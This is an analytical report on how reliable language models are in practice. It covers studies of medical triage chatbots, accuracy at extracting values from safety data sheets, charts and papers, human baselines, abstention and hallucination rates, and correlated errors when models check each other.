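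When the model had to answer with a letter, its accuracy was slightly higher on the cases rewritten in patients' wording. This is some evidence against the claim that real messages would make the chatbot do worse. But the rewrites kept every fact, including exact durations and the number of inhaler doses, which a worried patient might not mention.

OpenAI has since changed the model available to free users. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that physicians found fewer missed warning signs and missed referrals in answers from GPT-5.5 Instant, released in May, than in answers from older models. It also reports that the rate of health answers flagged for possible factual problems fell 71% over two months. This is evidence of progress, but OpenAI has an interest in showing it. A relative reduction also doesn't show how many errors remain, and the company gives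 no rate of missed emergencies.

### When members of the public use the model

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) let people decide what to tell the model. The researchers recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and gave each of them up to two of ten medical scenarios to imagine themselves in. Participants had to choose among five levels of care, from self-care to calling an ambulance, and name the conditions they had considered. The researchers randomly assigned them to use one of three models or to a control group that could use whatever they normally would at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website.

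The study took place in the autumn of 2024 and used GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, which were current then but are now very old. When given the full scenario and asked directly, the models named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time on average and chose the right level of care 56.3% of the time. Participants who used the models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2%. The control group did about as well at choosing the level of care, and its odds of naming a relevant condition were significantly higher, at 1.76 times those of participants who used the models.

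The models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of the conversations, compared with 95% when they were given the full scenario. One reason is that participants left out information. Of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, 16 began with a message that contained only part of the necessary information, and in nine of those the participant never mentioned any more symptoms.

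Participants also often left out relevant conditions that the models had suggested. If a relevant condition came up in about 69% of conversations and appeared in fewer than 34.5% of final answers, participants passed one on at most about half the times they could have. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were relevant. Participants listed 1.33, of which 39% were relevant, so they were only slightly better than chance at picking out good suggestions. The health workers in Kano had the same difficulty with a model's advice, despite their training.

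Small differences in wording sometimes greatly changed the model's advice. Two participants described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a type of bleeding around the brain, in very similar messages. One received advice to seek emergency care, and the other received advice to lie down in a dark room.

Part of the gap between the models and their users may come from the scoring, which counted an answer as correct if it named any relevant condition. Longer lists were therefore more likely to count as correct, and a model may list more conditions than a person does. The participants were also reading about symptoms rather than experiencing them. A person in pain might describe the symptoms better, or might panic and describe them worse. Neither point explains why participants who used a model named fewer relevant conditions than those who didn't, since both groups worked under the same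 rules.

Bean and colleagues also checked whether a benchmark would have predicted these results. They tested the models on the 236 MedQA exam questions about the conditions in their scenarios, and the models usually scored above the 60% pass mark. In several cases, a model scored over 80% on the questions about a scenario, while fewer than 20% of the people who used it for that scenario succeeded. Across models and scenarios, MedQA scores and users' results were largely uncorrelated.

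Having another language model play the patient is cheaper than using human participants. The researchers ran 300 such conversations, and the simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than the real participants. They were also too consistent, with either all ten or none choosing the right level of care in 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario. How often they named relevant conditions in a scenario was unrelated to how often real people did. An evaluator who relied on them would have overestimated the models and learned little about which scenarios were risky.

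Newer models might ask better questions and explain their suggestions more clearly. Bean and colleagues expected them to score higher on benchmarks but were unsure whether people using them would do better. The June results from OpenAI suggest that models have become better at asking for missing details, but physicians judged the responses, and nobody measured what patients did next. In *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, Ranji comments on the Oxford and ChatGPT Health studies and regards performance in real triage as the decisive test, on which human clinicians still do better.

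### High scores and results at work

Models with similar overall benchmark scores can have different strengths. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many benchmark results into a single number for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on the index and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. Astra set a record in mathematics, while Fable led by three points in software engineering.

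Epoch AI has also given models its own staff's work, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and judged the results as it would judge a colleague's. In October, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that the same two models led, with an average score of 65%. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported on their successors, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, and four other models. None of the six met the standard for employees, including the two with the highest scores on the index.

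Hong, Burnham and Bye give several reasons why a model's benchmark scores can differ from its performance on real work. Benchmark makers prefer tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train models to score well on benchmarks. A real task may also require a model to find out what it needs to know and use several tools.

An overall ranking on professional tasks can also hide a model's weakness in one field. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from eleven fields, including chip design, biology and law, but found it weak at software engineering. The best model for an office therefore depends on its mix of work. Suppose one model fails on 10% of legal tasks and 30% of programming tasks, while another fails on 20% of each. The first model will fail less often only in an office that has more legal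 tasks than programming tasks.

None of these tasks closely resembles looking up a dose, and a 65% score for the quality of a research plan does not mean that 35% of its facts are wrong. Still, the results suggest that when a hospital is choosing between two models with the same score, one may be much worse at the hospital's own mix of questions. This is another reason to test both on past requests from its wards.

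## Whether models extract facts reliably from documents, tables and charts

Nurses and technicians often need a number from a specific document, such as this year's dosing guideline or the safety sheet for a solvent, so the model has to find it there instead of recalling it. Companies also use models to extract facts in advance from the text, tables and charts of thousands of documents and store them in a database. Errors in the database can last a long time because people who look up a number there may never see the page it came from.

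### From page to database

An extraction system usually works in three steps.

1. **Page to input.** A program converts the document to plain text, or passes the page to the model as an image.
2. **Input to fields.** The model fills in a schema, which is a fixed list of fields such as "eight-hour exposure limit". It should leave a field empty if the document gives no value.
3. **Fields to database.** Another program checks the format, tidies the values and stores them.

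Suppose a table in the solvent's sheet lists limits of 50 parts per million (ppm) averaged over eight hours and 100 ppm for fifteen minutes. Converting the sheet to text can separate the numbers from their column headings, so the model may confuse the two limits. *Performance of two large language models for data extraction in evidence synthesis* stresses the need for accurate PDF parsing for this reason. Plain text also omits the hazard pictograms, which are images. A model that receives the page as an image can process them, but it may misread a digit.

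In the second step, the model may choose the wrong column, or supply a typical limit from memory when the sheet gives none. The third step can make a correct answer wrong. *Self-Ensembling Vision-Language Models for Chart Data Extraction* (Berkane, Wang and Majumder, 2026) describes a program that strips commas from numbers. That works for "1,500", but it would turn "0,5", the European form of 0.5, into 5.

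A wrong number is harder to notice than a broken table. If a row is missing or a column has shifted, somebody will probably notice or the file won't load, but a limit of 100 ppm in place of 50 looks normal. *Making Multimodal LLMs Reliable Chart Data Extractors* (He, Peng and colleagues, 2026) measured the two kinds of error separately. Gemini 2.5 Flash produced a table with the right rows and columns for 194 of 200 charts (97%). In a test on 50 other charts, each drawn with and without printed values, the model's values were off by an average of 1.3% when it could read the printed numbers and 7.2% when it had to estimate them from the axes.

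### Ten chemical safety data sheets

*Benchmarking Large Language Models for Safety Data Extraction* (Grill, Bayer and Berlinger, 2026) tested models on safety data sheets, which describe a chemical's hazards and how to handle it. It used ten recent sheets from a public database, by manufacturers including BASF and Merck, and defined 235 fields. Some fields held a single word, and others held lists, concentration ranges or tables of limits.

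Three of the four models received each sheet both as text and as a PDF or image. The fourth, Llama 3.1 70B, can only read text. The researchers tested each of these seven pairings of model and input with three kinds of prompt, making 21 configurations. The prompts were plain instructions, instructions with worked examples, and instructions to reason step by step. The table shows accuracy averaged over the three prompts.

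| Model | Text | PDF or image |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 82% | 73% |
| GPT-4o | 80% | 76% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 79% | 77% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 69% | – |

The paper reports that text had an advantage of four to nine points, which is right for GPT-4o and Gemini, but Claude's gap was only two points. All ten sheets were digital files, so the result may not hold for scanned sheets, where a program first has to recognise the letters.

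Gemini with text and step-by-step reasoning scored highest, at 84%. It missed 14% of the fields that were present and filled in 11% of those that should have been empty. An invented first-aid instruction may be more dangerous than a missing one, because a reader who sees a blank knows to check the sheet.

These three figures are slightly inconsistent. By the paper's definitions, the model was right on 86% of the fields that were present and 89% of those that were absent, so its overall accuracy should lie between the two. The reported accuracy is below both in all 21 configurations. This might be because of how the researchers averaged over sections of the sheets, or because wrong values lowered the accuracy without counting as missed or invented fields. The paper gives no separate rate for wrong values, which would be the most useful figure for the technician.

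Nearly all of the more than 50,000 extracted fields mentioned in the abstract come from running 21 configurations on the same ten sheets (235 fields × 10 sheets × 21 configurations = 49,350). One sheet with an odd layout could cause dozens of errors in every configuration, so the effective sample size is much closer to ten than to 50,000.

*Automated data extraction for systematic reviews* (Vivekanantha, Kahlon and colleagues, 2026) reports a test in which GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro extracted 48 fields from each of eight papers on knee surgery. Both models were fully correct in 315 of the 384 fields (82%), with a published 95% confidence interval of 78.2% to 85.9%. That interval treats the fields as independent, but the share correct ranged from 60.4% in one paper to 89.6% in another. Treating the eight papers as the sample gives an interval of about 74% to 90%, which is twice as wide. Grill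 and colleagues don't give results for individual sheets, but they used only ten, so Gemini's three-point lead over GPT-4o's best result could easily come from the choice of sheets.

The four models in the safety sheet study date from 2024 and early 2025, and their developers have since replaced them. Newer models still make extraction errors, although the tasks in the two studies differ too much to show how much extraction has improved. In the knee surgery study, GPT-5.2 was fully correct in 85.4% of fields and Gemini 3 Pro in 84.9%. The marking was strict, since a correct count without its percentage earned only "partially correct". GPT-5.2 made outright errors in 6.5% of fields and Gemini 3 Pro in 5.5%.

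*Systematic Literature Reviews With Two Multi-Agentic Systems And Human-In-The-Loop* (2026) describes a harder case, a table of results from a cancer trial with 12 rows for different groups of patients. In a single attempt, Gemini 3.1 Pro made at least one error in each of eight rows and left out two. When the same model worked inside a system that made it reread the source and correct its first answers, it got the whole table right. The example shows that the surrounding system can matter as much as the model, but it doesn't show how often a single attempt fails, because the researchers chose this table to illustrate such a failure.

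### How many correct fields make a correct sheet

Grill and colleagues compare their results with a 90% threshold that they say is commonly required for real-world deployment, but they cite no source for it. It is a strange standard for a document with 235 fields, because a model that gets 90% of them right would average 23 or 24 errors per document.

If a is the accuracy per field and the errors are independent, the probability that a whole sheet is correct is a^235.

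| Accuracy per field | Average errors per sheet | Sheets with no errors |
|---|---|---|
| 84% | 37.6 | almost none |
| 90% | 23.5 | almost none |
| 99% | 2.4 | 9% |
| 99.9% | 0.24 | 79% |
| 99.99% | 0.02 | 98% |

Even at 99.9% accuracy per field, about one sheet in five would contain an error if errors were independent. In practice, errors tend to cluster. At that accuracy, 1,000 sheets would contain 235 errors, and if these came five to a sheet, only 47 sheets, or about 5%, would be affected. Clustering helps a company that can recognise the layouts that cause errors, but a technician who needs one of those 47 sheets would be working from a sheet with five errors.

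Users may also not need every field on a sheet to be correct. A wrong exposure limit could hurt someone, while a misspelt supplier's name is unlikely to, so it makes little sense to set the same accuracy threshold for all 235 fields. If ten fields are critical and a model extracts each with 99.9% accuracy, about 99% of sheets would have all ten right. A company with 5,000 sheets would still have about 50 with a critical error, but people could check ten fields per sheet far more easily than 235.

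Grill and colleagues also recommend that people check fields such as hazards, first aid and protective equipment. Their overall ranking of the models is less suited to safety-critical use because it weights accuracy at 70%, speed at 20% and cost at 10%, so a model can make up for some wrong answers by being quick and cheap.

### Reading values from charts

Some facts, such as how a solvent's vapour pressure rises with temperature, appear only in a chart. Models can sometimes answer questions about medical images without seeing the images, but a number that has to be read from a curve is hard to guess.

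*MatSciBench* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,340 questions from materials science textbooks, 315 of which include an image. Numerical answers counted as correct if they were within 5% of the correct value. GPT-5, now an old model, answered 75% of the text-only questions correctly and 53% of those with images. The two sets contain different questions, so the images may not account for the whole gap.

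The seven models gave about 1,200 wrong answers on the image questions. The researchers classified 781 of these, leaving out those that were ambiguous, unreadable to the grading program or wrong only in format. In 68.9% of the classified errors, the model had misread the figure. Gaps in subject knowledge accounted for 16.9%, and calculation errors for 6.9%. Accuracy depended heavily on the kind of image. It was 66.5% for data tables, 46.4% for phase diagrams and 26.8% for mechanical plots, which often require a precise reading from a curve.

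A model may take in a chart and still fail to use it. *Encoded but Not Routed* (Kumar, Ho and colleagues, 2026) tested three fairly small open models on 162 claims from scientific papers. The models had to decide whether data supported each claim, with the same data shown either as a table or as one of four charts. Earlier work had found that models do this better with tables.

The researchers trained a simple classifier to predict the right answer from a model's internal activity. For one model, InternVL3-8B, the classifier was right for 82.7% of the claims with basic bar charts, while the model's own answers were right for only 56.2%, not far above guessing. The relevant information therefore seems to have been inside the model, which didn't use it well. The researchers acknowledge that they used the test data to pick the model's best-performing layer, which favors the classifier's score.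 They supplied the tables as structured text and the charts as images, so the comparison between tables and charts resembles the choice between text and image in the safety sheet study.

He and colleagues built a larger test of chart reading with 3,600 charts, none of which had values printed on them. They measured each error relative to the largest value in the chart:

error = |extracted value − true value| / largest value in the chart

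GLM-4.5V had the lowest average error of the eleven existing models, at 5.9%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash had 6.7%. Gemini's error was 2.6% on scatter plots and 28% on radar charts, whose axes extend from a shared center. A small model that the researchers trained for the task had an average error of 4.9%.

This measure is reasonable for judging how well a model reads a chart, but it can hide serious errors in small values. On a chart that goes up to 100, reading 6 instead of 1 counts as an error of 5%, although 6 is six times the true value. Some of the typical mistakes would also be serious in a safety document. Models smoothed over sudden spikes in line charts and miscounted the digits in large numbers, which can make a value ten times too big or too small.

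Newer models did much worse on difficult charts than their scores on a popular benchmark suggest. Berkane and colleagues compared that benchmark, ChartQA, which uses real charts, with 1,000 charts they generated from World Bank data. ChartQA's charts are often simple, with the numbers printed on them. The generated charts have no printed values and contain about seven times as many data points on average. The scores below run from 0 to 100 and combine correct labels with correct values. A value that is off by 10% or more gets no credit.

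| Model | ChartQA | World Bank charts |
|---|---|---|
| TinyChart | 95.2 | 28.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.2 | 87.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 87.7 | 61.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 84.8 | 51.3 |

The three general models score within 3.4 points of one another on ChartQA but are 36.6 points apart on the new charts. A company that relied on ChartQA would have chosen TinyChart, a specialist model trained on ChartQA's training examples, which came last of the four on the new charts. The World Bank charts are artificial, and real documents have other complications, such as poor scans and overlapping notes. *A Pathway to General-Purpose Scientific AI* (D'Souza, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) cites work on real plots from materials science in which models identified the axes and trends but invented or left out data points where the markers were crowded.

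The best results come from a much narrower task. *Beyond Text and Tables* (Roy, Grisan and colleagues, 2026) tested the ComProScanner system on 50 papers about piezoelectric ceramics, which produce an electric charge under pressure. The system had to use the text, tables and figures to match each material's composition with one measured property. With Gemini 3 Flash, it reached a composition accuracy of 0.97 on the 48 papers that the researchers could evaluate. It found 95% of the data points, and 96% of those it reported were correct.

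It helped that the system looked for a single property with a known unit and selected figures by keywords in their captions, and that values counted as correct within a stated tolerance of 0.5 to 2 units. One of the two missing papers dropped out because its values depended on the environment and the system failed to record them. Exposure limits similarly depend on the length of exposure. The choice of model also mattered, since GPT-5.1 reached only 0.78 in the same system. Still, ComProScanner is good evidence that extraction can be accurate when developers define the target narrowly and test the system on it. A company that needed only exposure limits could define and test its system this way.

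### Comparisons with human extractors

Researchers have compared models directly with people at extracting data for systematic reviews, which gather the results of all the studies on a medical question. Normally, two people extract the data from each study independently and then resolve any disagreements. These reviewers also make mistakes, and the model did better than they did in the largest of these comparisons.

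*Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* reports that the otto-SR system extracted data with 93.1% accuracy, compared with 79.7% for people. According to the conference version, the sample was 4,495 data points from seven reviews, and the human figure is for the usual method with two extractors. At those rates, the system would get about 310 of the 4,495 wrong and the people about 910. The researchers decided the correct answers after a blinded review of the original extractions. Blinding guards against favouritism, but if the reviewers concentrate on disagreements, mistakes that the model and the people share can remain in the answer key.

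*Artificial intelligence-assisted data extraction with a large language model* (Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues, 2025) tested a model and a person together, and ran its comparison within reviews that were already under way. According to the preprint, *AI-Assisted Data Extraction with a Large Language Model*, the study covered six reviews and used three versions of Claude, all now old, with a person checking everything they extracted. Vivekanantha and colleagues report that this arrangement was 91% accurate and saved time. The accuracy figure is weak evidence of how accurate Claude was alone, because it includes the corrections people made.

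Several smaller studies ask whether a model could replace the second person.

- *ChatGPT-4o can serve as the second rater for data extraction* rated 92.4% of the model's answers as correct or satisfactory and 5.2% as completely false. False answers were more common when the paper didn't contain the information at all, which matches the invented fields on the safety sheets.
- Helms Andersen, Marcussen and colleagues, in *Using Artificial Intelligence Tools as Second Reviewers for Data Extraction*, found that ChatGPT and a research tool called Elicit scored between 88.8% and 92.2% on three measures. They counted seven invented answers, 4% of the data.
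- *Automating the data extraction process for systematic reviews using GPT-4o and o3* reports 75.3% accuracy for o3 on newly published trials. In both of the datasets where the researchers compared them, words such as drug names were more accurate than numbers. On another set of trials, accuracy rose from 84.4% to 96.3% after the researchers adjusted their method, so the higher figure may be partly the result of fitting the method to those trials.

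These percentages all depend on answer keys written by people, who often disagree about what a paper reports. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Systematic Literature Review of Disease Spread Models* (2026) compares GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 with a human extraction of 536 papers. The human extractors agreed with one another 74% of the time on average. If one person's answers were the key, a second careful person would score about 74%, and so might an excellent model.

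Two readers can extract different answers from the same document without either being wrong. *OpenExtract* (2026) reports that many questions in its review had no single correct answer, and that two researchers agreed with each other much more than with any of three models. Its developers expected this, because the researchers had discussed how to interpret the fields and could not put all of that discussion into the prompt. The test covered only ten papers. An exposure limit is simpler because the sheet states one number, which two careful readers should both find, so human disagreement on other questions does little to excuse a model that gets the limit wrong.

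### Repeating the extraction

A model may extract different numbers from the same page on a second attempt. When Berkane and colleagues ran TinyChart 20 times on each of their World Bank charts, at least one run differed from the others for 99.4% of the charts. In 49% of cases, even the number of rows or columns varied.

These differences can serve as a warning. The researchers' method lines up the tables from several runs and takes the median of the values in each cell. It then measures how much the runs disagree:

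uncertainty = median distance of the values from their median / size of that median

Suppose five runs give an exposure limit of 48, 50, 50, 52 and 150 ppm. The median is 50. The one bad reading doesn't affect it, but would raise the average to 70. The distances from the median are 2, 0, 0, 2 and 100. Their median is 2, so the uncertainty is 2/50, or 4%. A cell with readings of 20, 50 and 90 would have an uncertainty of 60%, high enough that a person should check the page.

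Taking medians improved the scores of all five models the researchers tried it on, mostly by a few points and at most by about eight. Qwen3-VL, for example, rose from 52.9 to 56.2 on the World Bank charts. Charts with more disagreement between runs tended to have less accurate tables, but the correlation was only −0.30 to −0.37, depending on how the researchers summarised each chart's uncertainty. Many charts with little disagreement must therefore have had poor tables.

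As with majority voting on arithmetic problems, repetition can't expose a mistake the model makes every time. If the model always takes the solvent's limit from the fifteen-minute column, every run gives 100 and the measured uncertainty is zero. Berkane and colleagues therefore describe their measure as a diagnostic, not a probability that the answer is right.

Using two different models reduces this problem, because they may not make the same mistakes. The review article *Applications of Large Language Models in Medical Research* reports about 80% accuracy for single models and 94% for the answers on which GPT-4-turbo and Claude 3 Opus agreed, which still leaves 6% of the agreed answers wrong.

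In the knee surgery study, Vivekanantha and colleagues state that at least one of the two models was fully correct in 95.1% of fields, but their table adds up to 339 of 384, or 88.3%. Either figure is useful only if someone can tell which model is right. The models gave the same answer in 342 fields, but both were fully correct in only 315, so at least 27 of the shared answers were incomplete. A reviewer who opened the papers only where the models disagreed would have missed all of these. Both models were wrong in another 15 fields, and the reviewer would also have missed any where they made the same mistake.

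Asking a model to check its own work is less promising. When Zhang, Jia and colleagues had five models review their answers to the textbook questions, the models made 342 correct answers wrong and corrected 233 wrong ones. Most of the new errors came from identifying a mistake that wasn't there. These were older models that don't reason at length before answering, and they had nothing new to check against, whereas the model in the cancer trial example went back to the PDF.

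### When human checking catches errors

A person is unlikely to catch a wrong value without comparing it with the source. A tool built by He and colleagues makes this comparison easy by drawing the extracted values as dots on top of the original chart. The user can see a misplaced dot at once and drag it to the right place. Twelve people used the tool on 24 real charts and took about 33 seconds for a chart with 15 values, spending most of that time marking the axes.

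This shows that checking can be quick. It doesn't show how many errors people would miss at work, with nobody to check after them, because in the study an experimenter confirmed that every value was accurate before letting the participant go on to the next chart.

The same approach works for text if the system highlights the passage each value came from. A checker would then see the highlighted 100 under the heading "15 minutes". In *ReviewPilot* (2026), a system for systematic reviews, three values were corrected after checks against the source. Some corrections restored the number of participants in a study, and others removed labels that the papers didn't support. *ReviewPilot* gives examples but no error rate.

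People can't check everything, so some systems flag doubtful values for review. The system used on the cancer trial flags results with low or medium confidence, which are usually no more than 10% of the data. How much this helps depends on how many of the errors are flagged. Suppose a company has 10,000 critical values in its database and 200 are wrong. The system flags 1,000 values, including 120 of the errors, and the checkers catch and correct 90% of those, or 108. The error rate falls from 2% to about 0.9%, but 92 errors remain, and 80 of them are among the 9,000 values that nobody checked.

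The company should therefore also check a random sample of the unflagged values. A sample of 300 would contain two or three errors on average, enough to show that the flags were missing many errors. The checkers should read the number on the sheet before they see the model's answer, because people can be poor at spotting bad suggestions, as the health workers in Kano were.

Simple programs can find some errors. The last digit of a CAS number, the standard identifier for a chemical, is calculated from the others, so a program can detect most misread digits. A program can also flag an eight-hour limit that is higher than the fifteen-minute limit, which would reveal that a model had swapped the two columns but not that it had put 100 ppm in both fields.

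Empty fields need a separate check because the database shows the same blank whether the model missed a solvent's limit or the solvent has none. Checking the extracted values will not reveal missed limits, so somebody has to read the sheet and look for facts that are missing from the database.

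## What matching human accuracy shows about risk

In the largest comparison of data extraction for medical reviews, a system built on language models made about a third as many errors as people did. Two error rates are not enough to show that such a system would be the safer choice for a company with thousands of safety sheets. Human error rates can vary greatly with who does the work and in what conditions, and equally frequent errors can do different amounts of harm.

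### Who the people were

MMLU is a benchmark of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional medicine. In *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) estimated expert-level accuracy at about 89.8%. They used 95th-percentile scores from the real exams behind the questions, rather than giving the test to a panel of experts. For the US medical licensing examinations, that score was around 87%. Where they had no such information, they made an educated guess.

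The 89.8% therefore describes an imaginary person who is near the top in medicine, law, physics and dozens of other subjects. Even within medicine, most doctors who pass the exam score lower. A model that reached 90% would beat nearly every candidate on exam questions, but this would not show that it was as safe as an ordinary doctor with a reference book.

The same paper gives a second human score, 34.5%, for workers without special training on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Random guessing would score 25%. The largest version of GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020, nine points above these workers but 46 points below the paper's other human score.

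Individuals also differ widely within a group. In *MANBench*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) gave questions about pictures to 575 people in China, who averaged 62.3%, with a best score of 90.9%. A model that scored 75% would be well above the average but well below the best. The test conditions may also have affected the scores. The full set of 1,314 questions would have taken about ten hours, so the researchers split it into ten parts and let people skip questions that seemed too hard or unclear.

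Benchmark reports often omit the conditions under which people were tested. *HumanVQA* (2026) describes an audit of 101 benchmark reports. Of the 49 that had a human baseline, only one stated a time limit. Without one, a reader can't tell whether people missed a question because they didn't know the answer or because they were rushing. Details about the participants can also be missing. According to *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026), 189 people in the US and UK took a test called ReliabilityBench, but the published data contain nothing about them as individuals, so nobody can use the data to compare a model with, say, the participants who had studied science.

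*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of models' chemical and biological abilities, sets out what developers should disclose about a human baseline:

- how many people took part, what qualifications they had and how the evaluators recruited them;
- what resources they could use;
- how their test differed from the model's.

A developer without a human baseline should explain why one would be inappropriate or impractical and offer another point of comparison. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three developers' reports from spring 2025 with the whole standard, which covers much more than human baselines. Many of the recommended details appeared inconsistently, and a few appeared in none of the reports.

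### Equal averages with different errors

Even a well-documented human average can be close to a model's average by coincidence. In the *MANBench* results, InternVL2.5-78B-MPO, one of the better models, came within 2.5 points of the human average. The model is now old, but its results show how much information an average can leave out.

| Type of question | People (average) | InternVL2.5-78B-MPO |
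|---|---|---|
| All questions | 62.3% | 59.8% |
| Knowledge | 37.1% | 80.0% |
| Puzzles | 38.8% | 38.7% |
| Spatial imagination | 54.6% | 38.0% |
| Finding the missing corner of a picture | 81.6% | 45.6% |

The model scored 43 points higher than people on knowledge and 36 points lower on finding the missing corner. Replacing people with this model would hardly have changed the number of errors, but it would have moved many of them to tasks that people find easy.

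A model that matches human accuracy can still pose more risk, because workplaces design their checks around the mistakes people usually make. A hospital may store two drugs with similar names on different shelves, for example, because staff have confused them before. Suppose a pharmacist and a model are each wrong 2% of the time, and the hospital's checks catch 90% of the pharmacist's errors but only half of the model's, which are less familiar. Then 0.2% of the pharmacist's answers and 1% of the model's will be wrong and go unnoticed, so patients would be exposed to five times as many of the model's errors.

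### Easy questions asked more than once

Current models still make some mistakes that would be surprising in a person. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people can answer without special knowledge. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those at the front are not steaming. The questions come in families of four close variants, so the researchers could check whether a model that got one right also got the other three.

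The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. But when the researchers required consistently correct answers across repeated attempts and all the variants in a family of questions, the five averaged 85.8%, with individual scores from 80.5% to 92.4%. Most of these failures look like lapses rather than missing abilities, because the models could solve every family when given four attempts. Across all 18 models, the gap between succeeding with retries and succeeding consistently ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

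Part of this fall is arithmetic, because four independent answers that each have a 97% chance of being right will all be right only about 89% of the time. The stricter score therefore doesn't show an additional weakness, but it is closer to what a ward needs, because nurses ask for the same kinds of dose every day.

The selection of questions made the models look worse than they would on typical easy questions. Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five earlier models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, got it wrong at least once in four attempts. They also favoured questions on which a failure would look absurd. The scores show that leading models still fail on some elementary tasks, but not how common such tasks are in anyone's work.

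The kinds of errors models make are more informative about risk than their overall accuracy. Mistakes in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and giving models more time to reason helped far less with these than it did with text. A technician who photographs a safety sheet for a model to read depends on the model's visual perception.

People are inconsistent too, especially when a task needs judgement. *Scalable Conversational Assessment* (2026) cites a study in which 28 people marked computing students' work with the same marking guide and hardly agreed, and were inconsistent even when they marked the same work twice. The paper also reports that differences in examiners' strictness changed about one in 25 pass or fail results in a British clinical examination for doctors. These findings are a reason not to treat one expert's verdict as a fixed standard. They don't excuse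 the models' lapses, because marking is much harder than counting mugs.

### Answering without knowing

A pharmacist who doesn't know a dose can say so and look it up. Most benchmarks give no credit for this. An exception is AA-Omniscience, which tests knowledge of 42 topics in fields including health, law and engineering. The model has no documents or search tools, and its instructions are to answer only if it is confident. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, define a "hallucination rate" that measures how often a model guesses instead of abstaining:

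hallucination rate = wrong answers/(wrong answers + partly correct answers + abstentions)

The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among only the questions the model didn't get right, so a rate of 59% doesn't mean that 59% of all its answers are false. If the model answered 70% of the questions correctly, it would have answered 59% of the other 30% wrongly, or about 18% of the whole test.

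In November 2026, the rate was 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum effort, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra had the second-highest accuracy of any model on the same test, so high accuracy did not make it good at identifying questions it couldn't answer. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, had a rate of 50%.

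Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports rates of 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. It also gives each model's overall index, the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. From these figures, we can work out roughly how each model handled the whole test.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Abstained or partly correct |
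|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65% | 17% | 17% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 5% | 37% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 2% | 50% |

Which of the three models is best depends on how bad a wrong answer is. Suppose a correct answer earns one point, an abstention or partly correct answer earns none, and a wrong answer loses k points. Claude ranks first if k is less than about 0.6, Carbon if it is between 0.6 and about 4, and Argon if it is higher. In an ordinary accuracy score, k is zero. When a model abstains in a dose lookup, the nurse spends a minute or two checking the guideline, but a wrong answer can injure a child. Under this scoring, the hospital should therefore prefer Argon, even though it is the least accurate of the three.

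These figures overstate how often the models would be wrong on a ward, because the test uses questions that only an expert in the field would be likely to answer, and a hospital could give the model its guideline. Models have also improved quickly since the first version of the test came out in November 2025, when only three of the 36 models tested gave more right answers than wrong ones.

### When two checkers make the same mistake

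Hospitals often have a second person check a dose. If two checkers each miss 2% of errors independently, both will miss the same error only 0.04% of the time (0.02 × 0.02). If a language model checks the dose twice, the second run may add little protection because it may miss nearly all the same errors as the first.

For two checkers who each miss a share p of the errors, the share that gets past both is

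p² + r × p × (1 − p)

Here r is the correlation between the two checkers' misses. It is 0 if the misses are unrelated and 1 if the checkers always miss the same errors.

| Correlation between misses | Errors that get past both, per 10,000 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 4 |
| 0.1 | 24 |
| 0.5 | 102 |
| 1 | 200 |

Even a correlation of 0.1 makes the pair's error rate about six times what simple multiplication gives. Two nurses can also make the same mistake, for instance if both learned from the same outdated chart or if the second sees the first one's answer.

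Using models from different companies should help, but probably less than a buyer would hope. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (Bradley, 2024) found that models' wrong answers were systematically related. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) measured this on a much larger scale, using 71 models' answers to 14,042 four-option questions from MMLU. When both models in a pair got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten-option questions, the figures were 42% and 13%.

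More accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. The benchmark itself may explain some of this agreement. If the answer key is wrong, two good models will both have their correct answers marked as errors, and such questions make up a larger share of a strong model's apparent errors. Some questions also have one especially tempting wrong option, which could mislead people too.

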